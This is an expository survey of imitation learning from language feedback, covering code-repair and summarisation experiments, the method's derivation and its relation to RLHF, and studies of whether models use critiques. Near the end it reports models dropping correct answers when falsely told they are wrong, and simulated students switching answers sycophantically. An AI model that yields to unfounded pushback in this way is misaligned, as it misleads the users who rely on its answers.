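- Problems 11–110 were for the final test, including those the model could already solve.
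- Problems 111–310 were for training the reviser. Chen and colleagues used 44 problems on which all 30 of the model's programs had failed.
- Problems 311–974 were for producing revisions. Here they used 128 problems on which all 30 programs had failed.

For each problem, annotators saw up to 10 of the failing programs and picked one that looked easy to fix. They wrote a critique of it, then repaired the program with as few edits as possible. Chen and colleagues discarded an annotation if the repaired program failed a test, the critique was wrong, or the repair changed at least half of the program.

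With one worked example in the prompt, only 2.0% of CodeGen-Mono's revisions passed the tests. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy to revise programs, using 44 problems reserved for this purpose. Its input was the faulty program and the critique, and its target was the human repair. On the other 128 problems, 19% of its programs passed, and it solved 61% of the problems at least once in 30 attempts. It did worse when a critique described several bugs, which suggests that annotators should address one bug at a time.

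This produced 78 working programs, one for each problem the reviser had solved. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono on them. They count 122 critiques, 44 for the reviser and 78 for the final model. Their count excludes 50 critiques that never led to a working program, but nobody could have known in advance which ones these would be, so the full number is 172. Training the reviser also took 44 human repairs, although ILF is supposed to work without them.

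The main measure was pass@1, the probability that a single program passes all the tests. A second measure, pass@10, is the probability that at least one of ten programs does. If c of n programs for a problem are correct, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With 3 correct programs out of 30, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 72%.

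| Training data for CodeGen-Mono | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected revisions (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| MBPP reference programs | 22% | 63% |
| None | 26% | 59% |

All three fine-tuned models trained on the same problems. Fine-tuning on the reference programs reduced pass@1 from 26% to 22%, even though the programs were correct. Chen and colleagues suspected that these programs were too unlike the ones CodeGen-Mono normally wrote. To check, they measured each program's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. The distributions looked similar overall, but more of the reference programs had a perplexity above 100.

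Most of ILF's 14-point advantage over training on reference programs could come from starting with the model's own draft. People wrote both the reference programs and the human repairs, but each repair was a small edit to a program CodeGen-Mono had written. Training on repairs gave a pass@1 11 points higher than training on reference programs. Training on critique-guided revisions added another 3 points, which is not much on a test of 100 problems. A developer with enough human repairs might therefore not need critiques. The summary study had no equivalent comparison, because its annotators wrote their summaries from scratch instead of editing the drafts.

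Chen and colleagues add that a model has to change less to learn from revisions than from reference programs. They did not measure this change, and the KL figures for summaries suggest the opposite.

The reviser did not need special training. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the revisions from human critiques, with two worked examples in the prompt, the final models scored 34% and 32%, respectively. GPT-4 was by far the most capable reviser but led to the lowest score. The differences are small, but they provide no evidence that a stronger reviser automatically produces better training data for a weak model.

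### Repeating the process

In principle, ILF can run for many rounds, with people criticising the mistakes that remain after each one. All the results above come from a single round. Scheurer and colleagues also tried two and three rounds on summaries, with only 100 critiques per round.

The researchers started with GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 revisions and trained two copies of it further. The first copy trained on 100 more revisions of text-davinci-001's drafts. For the second, annotators criticised the fine-tuned model's own summaries of the same posts, and the copy trained on revisions of those summaries. Evaluators preferred the second copy 53.2% of the time, with a standard error of 1.9 points, which is weak evidence that fresh critiques help.

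Training round by round showed no benefit over the simpler alternative of collecting all the critiques in one round and training GPT-3 once on the revisions. Models trained round by round won 49.4% of comparisons with this alternative after two rounds and 50.9% after three. Scheurer and colleagues also trained the original GPT-3 on the pooled revisions from every round. This version won 48.9% with two rounds of data and 55.6% with three.

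The researchers suspect that a model trained in stages forgets some of what it learned earlier, so it doesn't get the full benefit of the better data that later rounds produce. This fits the three-round result, though they could not explain why pooling had failed to help with two rounds. The experiments also used only 100 to 300 critiques in total, and ILF with 100 had done worse than the untuned instruction model. The results are therefore weak evidence of what repeated rounds would do with thousands of critiques.

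### Later systems

Most later systems keep the draft, the critique and the revision, but use the result for something other than simple imitation. An early exception was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Scheurer and colleagues describe as ILF for a dialogue assistant with model-written critiques.

*UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports a more recent attempt at simple imitation, in which none of the versions tried improved the model's images. A single model generated an image, criticised it and judged whether it was acceptable. If it was not, the model rewrote the prompt using its critique and generated a second image from the same random noise. If the model accepted the second image, the researchers fine-tuned it to produce that image from the original prompt. Generating images is very different from writing text, so this result doesn't refute ILF. But the model was also its own critic, reviser and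 selector, so the training data contained no outside judgement of the kind that annotators and unit tests had supplied.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), human annotators marked the passages they disliked in a response and explained why, and the model rewrote those passages one at a time. Each rewrite and the version before it then became a preference pair. This keeps the faulty text as an example of what to avoid, whereas ILF discards it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also turns revisions into preference pairs, but trained models write the critiques.

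Other researchers have moved the procedure into reinforcement learning, usually with a model as the critic. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes a test on problems that models still failed in all four attempts after reinforcement learning. With critiques, the models could correct some of these answers, which gave them successes to learn from where a score alone had given none. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model reads several drafts with their critiques and combines them into one revision. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a judge's comments to obtain a better second output, then trains the model to make the improvement without the comments and to revise better with them.

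*FBOS-RL* (2026) raises a technical objection to much of this work. The model writes a revision with the critique in its prompt, but the update changes what it writes without the critique. A revision that is likely with the critique may be very unlikely without it, and a method that ignores the difference computes a biased gradient. The problem is more serious for reinforcement learning, where the standard formulas assume that the model produced the output from the same prompt it is now training on. Supervised fine-tuning can use a target from any source, so ILF can train on such a revision without this error, though it may still have trouble learning from a revision very unlike what the model would write unaided.

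## Why should imitating revisions improve the model?

ILF fine-tunes a model on text that it might never have written without a critique. Scheurer and colleagues justify this with a derivation that starts from an ideal distribution over outputs and ends with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best revision. Chen and colleagues adapt it to code. The derivation explains what a critique contributes, but its approximations remove most of the guarantees. It also assumes that the critiques, which people wrote in the main experiments, are good.

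### From an ideal distribution to one revision

Suppose a function R(x, y) gave the quality of any output y for a task x. An ideal model would produce good outputs more often than bad ones, following a target distribution:

p*(y | x) = exp(β · R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how strongly the target favours quality. At β = 0 every output is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best outputs.

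Training should bring the model π close to this target. ILF measures the distance by the KL divergence, which splits into two parts:

KL(p*‖π) = Σ p*(y | x) · log p*(y | x) − Σ p*(y | x) · log π(y | x)

Training can't change the first sum, because π does not appear in it. Minimising the divergence therefore means minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ p*(y | x) · log π(y | x). This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, averaged over targets drawn from p*. If we had samples from the ideal distribution, we could therefore minimise the divergence by fine-tuning on them.

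Nobody can, because computing Z(x) would mean scoring every possible text. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing samples from an easier distribution q, called the proposal, and correcting for the difference with weights:

Σ p*(y | x) · log π(y | x) = Σ q(y | x) · [ p*(y | x) / q(y | x) ] · log π(y | x)

The two sides are equal for any q that gives some probability to every possible output, but the choice of q matters a lot in practice. If q almost never produces a good output, a realistic number of samples will contain nothing worth imitating, and weighting the samples differently cannot fix that.

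The critique improves the proposal. Without critiques, the obvious proposal is the model itself, but on the 128 code problems used for revision, none of CodeGen-Mono's own programs had passed. ILF's proposal is instead the whole process of drafting, criticising and revising:

q(y | x) = Σ π(y₀ | x) · p(f | x, y₀) · ρ(y | x, y₀, f)

The sum is over all possible drafts and critiques, and p(f | x, y₀) is the probability that a person would write critique f about draft y₀. On the same 128 problems, 19% of the samples from this proposal passed the tests.

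The weights p*/q are harder to obtain. Nobody can sum over every critique a person might have written, so q(y | x) is unknown. Scheurer and colleagues assume that it is the same for all N revisions of a draft. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights, a step called self-normalisation, then cancels both q and Z(x):

wᵢ = exp(β · Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · Rⱼ)

In the last step, β goes to infinity, so the weight of the highest-scoring revision y* becomes 1 and the other weights become 0. This leaves the ILF loss, −log π(y* | x).

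### What the constant-q assumption hides

Scheurer and colleagues defend treating q as constant by saying that high-quality human feedback makes all the revisions equally good. But q is the probability of producing a revision, and two equally good revisions can have very different probabilities. If all the revisions were equally good, there would also be no reason to select one over another.

Suppose a reviser can write only three revisions of a draft, A, B and C, and a batch happens to contain each once.

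| Revision | R | True q | Weight at β = 1, constant q | Weight at β = 10, constant q | Weight at β = 1, true q | Weight at β = 10, true q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

With the true probabilities and β = 1, the worst revision, C, gets more than half the weight. The reviser writes C only a tenth of the time, so each appearance needs a large weight for C to reach its share of the target. Over 1,000 draws, A would appear about 600 times, B 300 times and C 100 times. The correct weights would then give them 44%, 32% and 24% of the total, in proportion to exp(βR).

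If we treat q as constant, the shares for the same 1,000 draws are 68%, 25% and 6%. The model then learns a distribution proportional to q · exp(βR), so it also picks up the reviser's habits. If the reviser tends to write long summaries, the trained model will too, even if length doesn't affect the selector's choices.

This is probably an improvement. The distribution exp(βR) favours fluent text only through the score, and the selector's score for a summary is between 0 and 1. At β = 10, the best summary is therefore at most about 22,000 times as likely as the worst string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ strings of 48 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so gibberish would have almost all the probability. The reviser rarely writes gibberish, and the constant-q assumption preserves that preference.

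The assumption also matters less as β grows. The ratio between the correct weights of A and C is:

w_A / w_C = exp(β · (R_A − R_C)) · q_C / q_A

The sampling probabilities contribute a fixed factor, 1/6 in this example, while the exponential grows without limit as β increases. A has the largest weight once β exceeds about 3. At β = 10 it has 90% of the weight with the true probabilities and 95% with a constant q, and its share approaches 100% in both cases as β grows. An implementation that keeps only the best revision can therefore choose among the available revisions without q.

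However, q still determines which revisions are available. If the reviser wrote A only 10% of the time, five draws would miss it 59% of the time, and ILF would train on something worse. The sampling probabilities also matter when scores tie. Every program that passes the unit tests has R = 1, so no value of β distinguishes between working programs. Choosing at random among passing revisions therefore favours programs that the reviser writes often, whereas correct weights would make all working programs equally likely, even strange ones.

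### The Bayesian reading

Scheurer and colleagues also derive ILF as a form of Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution and reweights each possibility by how well it fits some evidence. The result is called the posterior. In this case the prior is the model's current distribution π(y | x), and the evidence is the statement I = 1, meaning that the output is of high quality. The posterior is the distribution of the model's outputs given that they are good:

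p(y | x, I = 1) = π(y | x) · p(I = 1 | x, y) / p(I = 1 | x)

The denominator p(I = 1 | x) is the probability that the model's output is good, so training should increase it. For any distribution q over outputs, its logarithm has a lower bound:

log p(I = 1 | x) ≥ F(π, q) = Σ q(y) · log[ π(y | x) · p(I = 1 | x, y) / q(y) ]

Variational inference is the general technique of approximating a posterior by raising a bound like this one. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM) does so in two alternating steps:

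1. **Improve q while holding the model fixed.** The best possible q is the posterior, for which the two sides of the bound are equal.
2. **Improve the model while holding q fixed.** The only part of F that depends on the model is Σ q(y) · log π(y | x), so this step is supervised fine-tuning on samples from q.

If both steps are exact, a round can't reduce the average of log p(I = 1 | x) over the training tasks, because the lower bound equals this average before the second step, and the second step never lowers the bound.

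ILF replaces the exact first step with drafting, criticising, revising and selecting. The argument that this improves q is informal: a revision that uses an informative critique of a reasonable draft should be better than the draft. This is plausible, but a q that produces better outputs is not necessarily close to the posterior. The posterior favours good outputs to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, whereas a reviser following a critique may write a good output that the model would almost never produce unaided. The bound can then be far below log p(I = 1 | x), and raising it no longer necessarily raises the probability of a good output.

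The Bayesian reading connects ILF to RLHF, which usually maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The expectation is over outputs drawn from π, and π₀ is the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is a posterior with π₀ as the prior:

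π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

They also show that maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*). Writing out the penalty and collecting terms gives J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*), and log Z does not depend on π. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same result for language-model agents and notes that it was known from earlier work that treats control as inference. In these formulas β divides the reward, so a large β means a weak preference for quality, the opposite of its role in the ILF target.

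If π₀ gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and r equaled R, the best policy at β = 1 would give them 68%, 25% and 6%, the same shares that the constant-q assumption produced. ILF with a constant q and a finite β therefore has the same kind of target distribution as RLHF, but with the reviser instead of the original model as the prior.

The two methods are still not the same algorithm. In Korbak and colleagues' account of RLHF, the policy being trained is q and the prior stays fixed, whereas in ILF the revision process supplies q and training changes the prior. The divergences also run in opposite directions. ILF minimises KL(target‖policy), which is large when the policy gives low probability to outputs that are likely under the target, while RLHF minimises KL(policy‖target), which is large when the policy produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target. Both methods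 can correctly be called Bayesian inference, but that doesn't make evidence that RLHF works into evidence that ILF works.

### What the critique changes

Several older methods also train a model on its better outputs. They share a loss of this form:

L = −Σ wᵢ · log π(yᵢ | x)

They differ in where the outputs yᵢ come from and how the weights depend on quality.

| Method | Source of the candidates | Weights |
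|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | The model | Larger for higher rewards |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model | 1 for outputs that pass a filter, 0 for the rest |
| Expert iteration | The model with the help of search or another slow procedure | Usually 1 for the procedure's choice |
| ILF | A reviser that has read the draft and a critique | 1 for the selected revision, 0 for the rest |

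ILF is reward-weighted regression on revisions until the last step of its derivation, which turns it into rejection-sampling fine-tuning on revisions. It most closely resembles expert iteration if the critic and reviser together are treated as the expert, since they produce better outputs than the model can alone, and the model then learns to do without them. In all three comparisons, the critique changes the candidate outputs but leaves the loss the same.

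*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this family as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward, and includes in it STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, which train language models on filtered samples. Dropping the bad outputs keeps training stable, because the model cannot keep lowering the loss by pushing an output's probability towards zero. But the model then gets no direct signal about what to avoid. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text generation, especially reasoning. Policy-gradient methods can subtract a baseline from the reward, so that training lowers the probability of outputs that are worse than usual.

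According to *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), reducing the supervised loss raises a loose lower bound on expected reward, the reinforcement learning objective, which is a general reason to expect imitating good outputs to help. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data. A model that trains on its own filtered outputs starts at that policy, but a model trained with ILF starts away from it, because the reviser produced the data with a critique in its prompt. When a critique takes the reviser further beyond what the model can do, the revision contains more new information, but this argument for imitating it is weaker.

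Critiques should therefore be most useful on tasks where none of the model's own samples are good. Chen and colleagues chose such tasks for annotation. For about two-thirds of the MBPP problems, though, CodeGen-Mono had already written working programs, and fine-tuning on those programs, a form of rejection sampling, would have needed no human critiques and no reviser. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained this way, so it doesn't show how much of ILF's gain rejection sampling could have provided.

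### Gaps in the argument

The derivation averages over the whole distribution of tasks, but training uses only those with a usable revision. For the 50 code problems with no passing revision, all the weights were zero. Dividing zero by zero does not give a target, so the procedure drops these problems. They are presumably among the hardest, so the training set leans towards mistakes that the reviser could already fix. ILF also does not use the failed revisions. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) mentions one alternative, negative-aware fine-tuning, which also learns from incorrect outputs.

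Even if the argument were exact, it would apply only to the training tasks. The derivation doesn't cover generalisation, so it can't show that a model that learns to slice one list correctly will also slice another correctly. Training CodeGen-Mono on the correct MBPP reference programs, for example, made it worse on new problems.

Selector error is a larger problem for summaries than for code. The derivation treats R as the true quality of an output, but choosing summaries by text-davinci-001's scores was only slightly better than choosing at random. Letting β go to infinity makes this worse, because a small difference between two unreliable scores then determines which revision gets all the weight. Suppose that B is really the best summary in the example, and the selector has overrated A. With constant q, B would keep 32% of the weight at β = 1 but none in the limit. A moderate β would be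 a sensible hedge against a poor selector, though it would also mean training on more bad revisions. Drawing more revisions doesn't solve the problem, since a larger set gives the selector more chances to overrate something.

The same limit conflicts with one of ILF's stated aims, which is to train a model that produces a diverse set of good outputs. Scheurer and colleagues contrast this aim with reinforcement learning, which they describe as looking for the best policy. But as β goes to infinity, the target puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie, and ILF has no explicit penalty to prevent this. Korbak and colleagues call this concentration distribution collapse when it results from maximising reward without a KL penalty. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because any probability on a second-best output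 lowers the expected reward.

One round of fine-tuning is unlikely to take a model that far, and different tasks still have different targets. But keeping one revision per task discards variety. About 730 of the code reviser's 3,840 programs worked, but only 78 went into training. Some of the other working programs must have been near-duplicates, but training on several distinct solutions per problem would have fitted the stated aim better. ILF did raise pass@10, so any loss of variety in that round did not cancel the gain in accuracy.

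Korbak and colleagues argue that keeping a full, diverse distribution of outputs is useful even when a user wants one good summary. The distribution provides a measure of the model's uncertainty, and comparing several samples often gives a better answer than taking the most likely one.

With exact importance weights, bad critiques would make q a less efficient source of samples but would not change the training target. ILF drops these weights, so the selector has to reject every revision that a bad critique has made worse.

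Unit tests do this fairly well, because a reviser that follows a mistaken diagnosis will usually write a program that fails. Chen and colleagues had discarded incorrect critiques, so their main result doesn't show how many errors the method can tolerate. They also ran a version in which InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote both the critiques and the revisions. In a sample of 50 of its critiques, 14% found nothing to fix and 8% were irrelevant. The models trained on its revisions had a pass@1 of 19% and 25%, compared with 26% for the untrained model. The critiques may not be the cause, since the reviser had changed too, but the result is another reason not to assume that imitating revisions necessarily helps.

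Summaries have much less protection. The derivation requires a score for the summary's quality, but the score used came from asking text-davinci-001 whether the revision incorporated the critique. The two scores agree only when the critique is right. Suppose an annotator misreads a post and asks for the summary to mention a divorce, when the couple has only separated. The revision that states the divorce most clearly will then probably score highest, and the model will train on it.

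## Do models actually use the critique when they revise?

In refine-then-imitate training, a critique can affect the weights only through the revision. If the reviser doesn't use the critique, the annotator's work is wasted. This can happen even when the revision is better than the draft, because a capable model can often improve a draft without a critique.

It helps to ask separately whether the revision is better than the draft, whether it fixes the fault described in the critique, and whether the critique caused the fix.

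### Separating the critique from the second attempt

Evaluators can judge whether a revision is better by comparing it with the draft without knowing which is which. They also need to read the critique to judge whether the revision fixes the named fault. Neither comparison shows whether the critique caused the improvement, which requires a control in which the same model revises the same draft without the critique. If the model fixes the fault 70% of the time without the critique and 89% of the time with it, the critique accounts for only 19 of those 89 percentage points.

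This control still leaves some doubt, because any text that looks like criticism might lead the model to make bigger changes. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* sets out a stricter comparison, using model-written critiques of creative and professional writing. The same model revises the same drafts under four conditions:

- It receives no critique and is simply asked to improve the draft.
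- It receives a fixed comment asking for more clarity, relevance and general quality.
- It receives a critique written for a different draft.
- It receives the critique written for this draft.

The swapped critiques are as long and detailed as the matching ones, so any advantage of the matching critiques must come from their comments on the draft.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) shows that a test without such a control can mislead. Language models played students with a particular misconception, then received feedback that addressed either that misconception or something else. The matching feedback changed their answers barely more than the mismatched feedback did. Models that could already solve the problem usually switched to the right answer with either kind. A researcher who had tried only the matching feedback would have concluded that addressing the misconception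 had worked.

Improvement from extra attempts can also be mistaken for an effect of feedback. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 18% of a set of planning puzzles, and it reached that figure both with hints about what to do next and when the researchers only saved its progress and prompted it again. GPT-5-Thinking, however, achieved its best result, 68%, with hints. With a different style of prompt, its success rate fell as the feedback became more informative.

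*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) classified changes from wrong to right answers over repeated attempts by their cause, and attributed 47.7% of them to the feedback. This is weaker evidence than a control, because the cause is inferred from the model's output, but it suggests that feedback and repeated attempts can both contribute a lot in the same experiment.

### Early tests with GPT-3

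Scheurer and colleagues compared revisers of different sizes on a word-removal task that a model could hardly complete without using the feedback. Each sentence contained up to 10 offensive words, and the feedback listed up to three of them to remove. Nothing else in the prompt indicated which words to remove. Exact matches rose from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 38.5% for the largest. Tuning the largest model to follow instructions didn't help; that version scored 35.8%.

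These figures understate how often the models used the instruction, because an output counted as wrong if the model removed the right words but changed anything else in the sentence. The steep rise with model size is still informative.

The most important control was in the summary experiment, where text-davinci-001 revised drafts both with and without the hired annotators' critiques. Evaluators then compared the results with the drafts and judged whether each summary addressed the most important point in the critique.

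| Summary | Preferred to the draft | Addresses the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five revisions with a critique | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Revisions made without a critique already beat the draft most of the time. Adding the critique raised the win rate by 4.5 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain could be partly or entirely noise. It also raised the share of revisions that addressed the main point by 18.8 points, which is far too large to be noise. The critiques therefore clearly affected which fault the model fixed, but it is much less certain that they improved the summary. The 48-token limit may be one reason, since adding the fact an annotator wanted could mean leaving out another.

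The third row can't be compared directly with the first because the researchers did not select among several revisions written without a critique. The selector also read the critique, so some of the gain from selection comes from using the critique to choose a revision, not from the model revising better.

About half of the revisions missed the critique's main point, even though it was in the prompt, often as a single short sentence. Summaries that people wrote from scratch addressed it 74.0% of the time, though the writers weren't asked to follow a critique. However, the same worker wrote both the critique and the new summary, and would naturally include whatever the draft had left out. The 74.0% therefore doesn't show how often someone who hadn't seen the critique would address its main point by chance.

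### Near-ideal feedback

These results could simply reflect GPT-3's weakness. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger models and gave them far better feedback than most annotators could write.

In the experiment, one model attempts a problem. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini writes feedback based on the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where one exists, a full solution. Software masks the final answer if the feedback reveals it. The first model then tries again with the whole history in its prompt, for up to 10 rounds. The models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine sets of problems covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication.

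Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this accuracy with a target, the accuracy a model would achieve if it successfully used all the feedback it received. On AIME 2024, which consists of difficult competition mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15–25% below the target. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, they were 3–8% below. Models did worst on an artificial task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers. No model got more than 20% of these problems right, although both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at normal five-digit multiplication.

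GPT-4.1 mini's feedback still helped Llama 4 Maverick a lot, bringing it to 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. It had up to 10 rounds in both cases, so the difference comes from the content of the feedback and not from extra attempts. But some of the gain could come from following a worked solution, because the software masked only the final answer and the feedback could include intermediate steps that an ordinary critic wouldn't know.

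The models also made poor use of the simplest feedback, being told that an answer was wrong. On MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad sets of multiple-choice questions, they often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong. If they had never repeated a rejected option, they would eventually have reached the right one.

To find out why some problems remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini, another OpenAI model, classify the leftover errors from the two versions of Claude. Depending on the task and the version, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the model failed to incorporate sound feedback. It attributed most of the rest to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Some of the percentages may rest on very few problems. For example, the GPQA figure of 85.7% for Claude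 with extended thinking could be six out of seven.

The classification can't show that the model could have used the feedback but didn't, which is what the word "resistance" suggests. A student who is told "you made a mistake when you integrated by parts" may accept the comment and still be unable to integrate by parts, and a model can fail in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations:

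- **Confidence.** They measured the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its first answer. On five-digit multiplication, this didn't predict whether it would correct the answer.
- **Familiarity.** They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often Llama 3.3 had met the people and things in a question. Popular subjects were not consistently easier or harder to correct.
- **Length of the reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were hardly any more resistant to correction.
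- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so a common set of impossible questions doesn't explain the results.

These tests make each explanation less likely, but a lack of correlation doesn't rule one out. Average token probability, for instance, is a rough measure of confidence in an answer.

The researchers also tried two remedies. Making the sampling more random in each round produced more varied answers but barely improved accuracy. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the target. This second remedy does not require the model to understand the feedback any better, and on multiple-choice questions it is partly a process of elimination.

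### Critiques that the reviser cannot carry out

Much of the gap is plausibly due to a lack of ability. In a test from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, models of different sizes revised the same drafts for writing tasks using the same model-written critiques. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, scored how fully each revision followed its critique. Replacing a reviser of 3 to 8 billion parameters with one of 32 or 70 billion raised this score by 1.0 to 1.8 points out of 10 and increased the improvement over the draft by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

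Using a larger critic with the same reviser had a much smaller effect. The judge rated the larger critics' comments as better, but the revisions followed them about as closely as they followed the smaller critics' comments, and slightly less closely in two of the five comparisons.

In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model revised a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. A critic of the same size suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of these changes. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. The judge preferred this second critique, but the reviser adopted only scattered parts of it and scored 3.5 for following it, compared with 8.75 for the simpler one. The researchers chose this example because it showed the problem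 clearly, so it doesn't indicate how often revisers fail to follow the better critique.

The same limitation probably affects human critiques and may explain why Chen and colleagues' code reviser did worse when an annotator described several bugs at once.

### Comments from real users

Competition problems have known answers, but most complaints about chatbots concern open-ended responses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran the control without feedback on both planted errors and real complaints.

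The planted errors went into good answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, inserting a small error in a different way each time, for a total of 2,000. For example, it might change "install only if the user is an administrator" to "install only if the user is not an administrator". Gemini also wrote the feedback, pretending to be a user.

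For the real complaints, the researchers took 1,000 cases from public collections of conversations with chatbots. They used a model to remove comments that expressed only one user's taste, such as asking for a pasta recipe to be vegan when the original request hadn't mentioned that. A human annotator agreed with 86.1% of the model's decisions that were checked.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every faulty answer with and without the feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision resolved the problem.

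| Feedback and reviser | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 19 points |
| Real users, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 27 points |
| Model-written, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points |
| Model-written, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 points |

The paper also gives slightly different figures for Qwen3-8B on the planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the conclusion is the same. Both models used the feedback, and the smaller one benefited more because it fixed fewer faults without it. When the feedback came from real users, Gemini would have resolved most of the problems without it. Assuming feedback never prevented a fix, about a fifth of Gemini's successful revisions depended on it, compared with about half of Qwen's.

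The results for real users are less reliable. Human annotators checked samples of the judge's decisions, and Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance) was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. A comment like "that's not right" often contains too little information for the judge to determine whether the new answer is correct. The comparison also favours revisions written with the feedback, because addressing a user's comment is easier when the comment is in the prompt. The 19- and 27-point differences therefore show an effect on whether the model does what the user asked, but are only rough estimates of how many answers became correct.

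Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested how detailed feedback on planted errors needed to be. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the errors when revising without feedback, 59.5% when told only that there was a problem, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when also told how to fix it. About a third of the benefit came from knowing that something was wrong, and nearly half came from being told the fix. Knowing what the problem was helped, but the model often couldn't work out the fix itself.

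### Following a wrong critique

A model that used every critique would also use the mistaken ones. *Feedback Friction* can't detect this problem because the researchers asked models to try again only after a wrong answer.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model uses feedback when it revises by giving it deliberately false feedback. The model answered questions about chemical reactions, then received a fixed message saying its answer was wrong or right, regardless of whether it was. It could see its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it. Sampling again can change an answer by chance, so the researchers compared the revised answer with a fresh one generated without feedback.

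When told that its answer was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its incorrect ones. It seems to have treated the message more as an instruction to change the answer than as evidence to weigh. At these rates, telling the model that every answer is wrong can raise accuracy only if fewer than about a fifth of the answers were initially right. The damage was greatest after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Telling the model that it was right helped by less than one percentage point.

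The wording of a critique may matter more than the criticism itself. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" made it change four of 20 correct answers to wrong ones, while some other models changed none. Critiques that examined the reasoning without stating that the answer was wrong caused no such changes in the two models tested, but adding a line saying that the model had previously made an incorrect judgement did. The test used only 20 correct answers per model, but the result suggests that critics should describe a possible flaw without giving a verdict they aren't sure of.

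A critic who lacks information is a more common problem than false messages written by researchers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system revised its answers using feedback from a model that had not seen the material the answers were supposed to follow. The final answers were worse than the first ones on both instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following they got worse with each round. Showing the critic the user's request didn't solve the problem if it still couldn't see the constraints. The critics in this experiment were models, but a person who criticises a summary without reading the original document could cause similar damage.

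These results don't contradict *Feedback Friction*. A model can easily change its answer because someone says it is wrong, yet fail to make the change that would correct it. A critique can therefore have a large effect on a revision even if the model uses its content poorly.

### What this does to the training data

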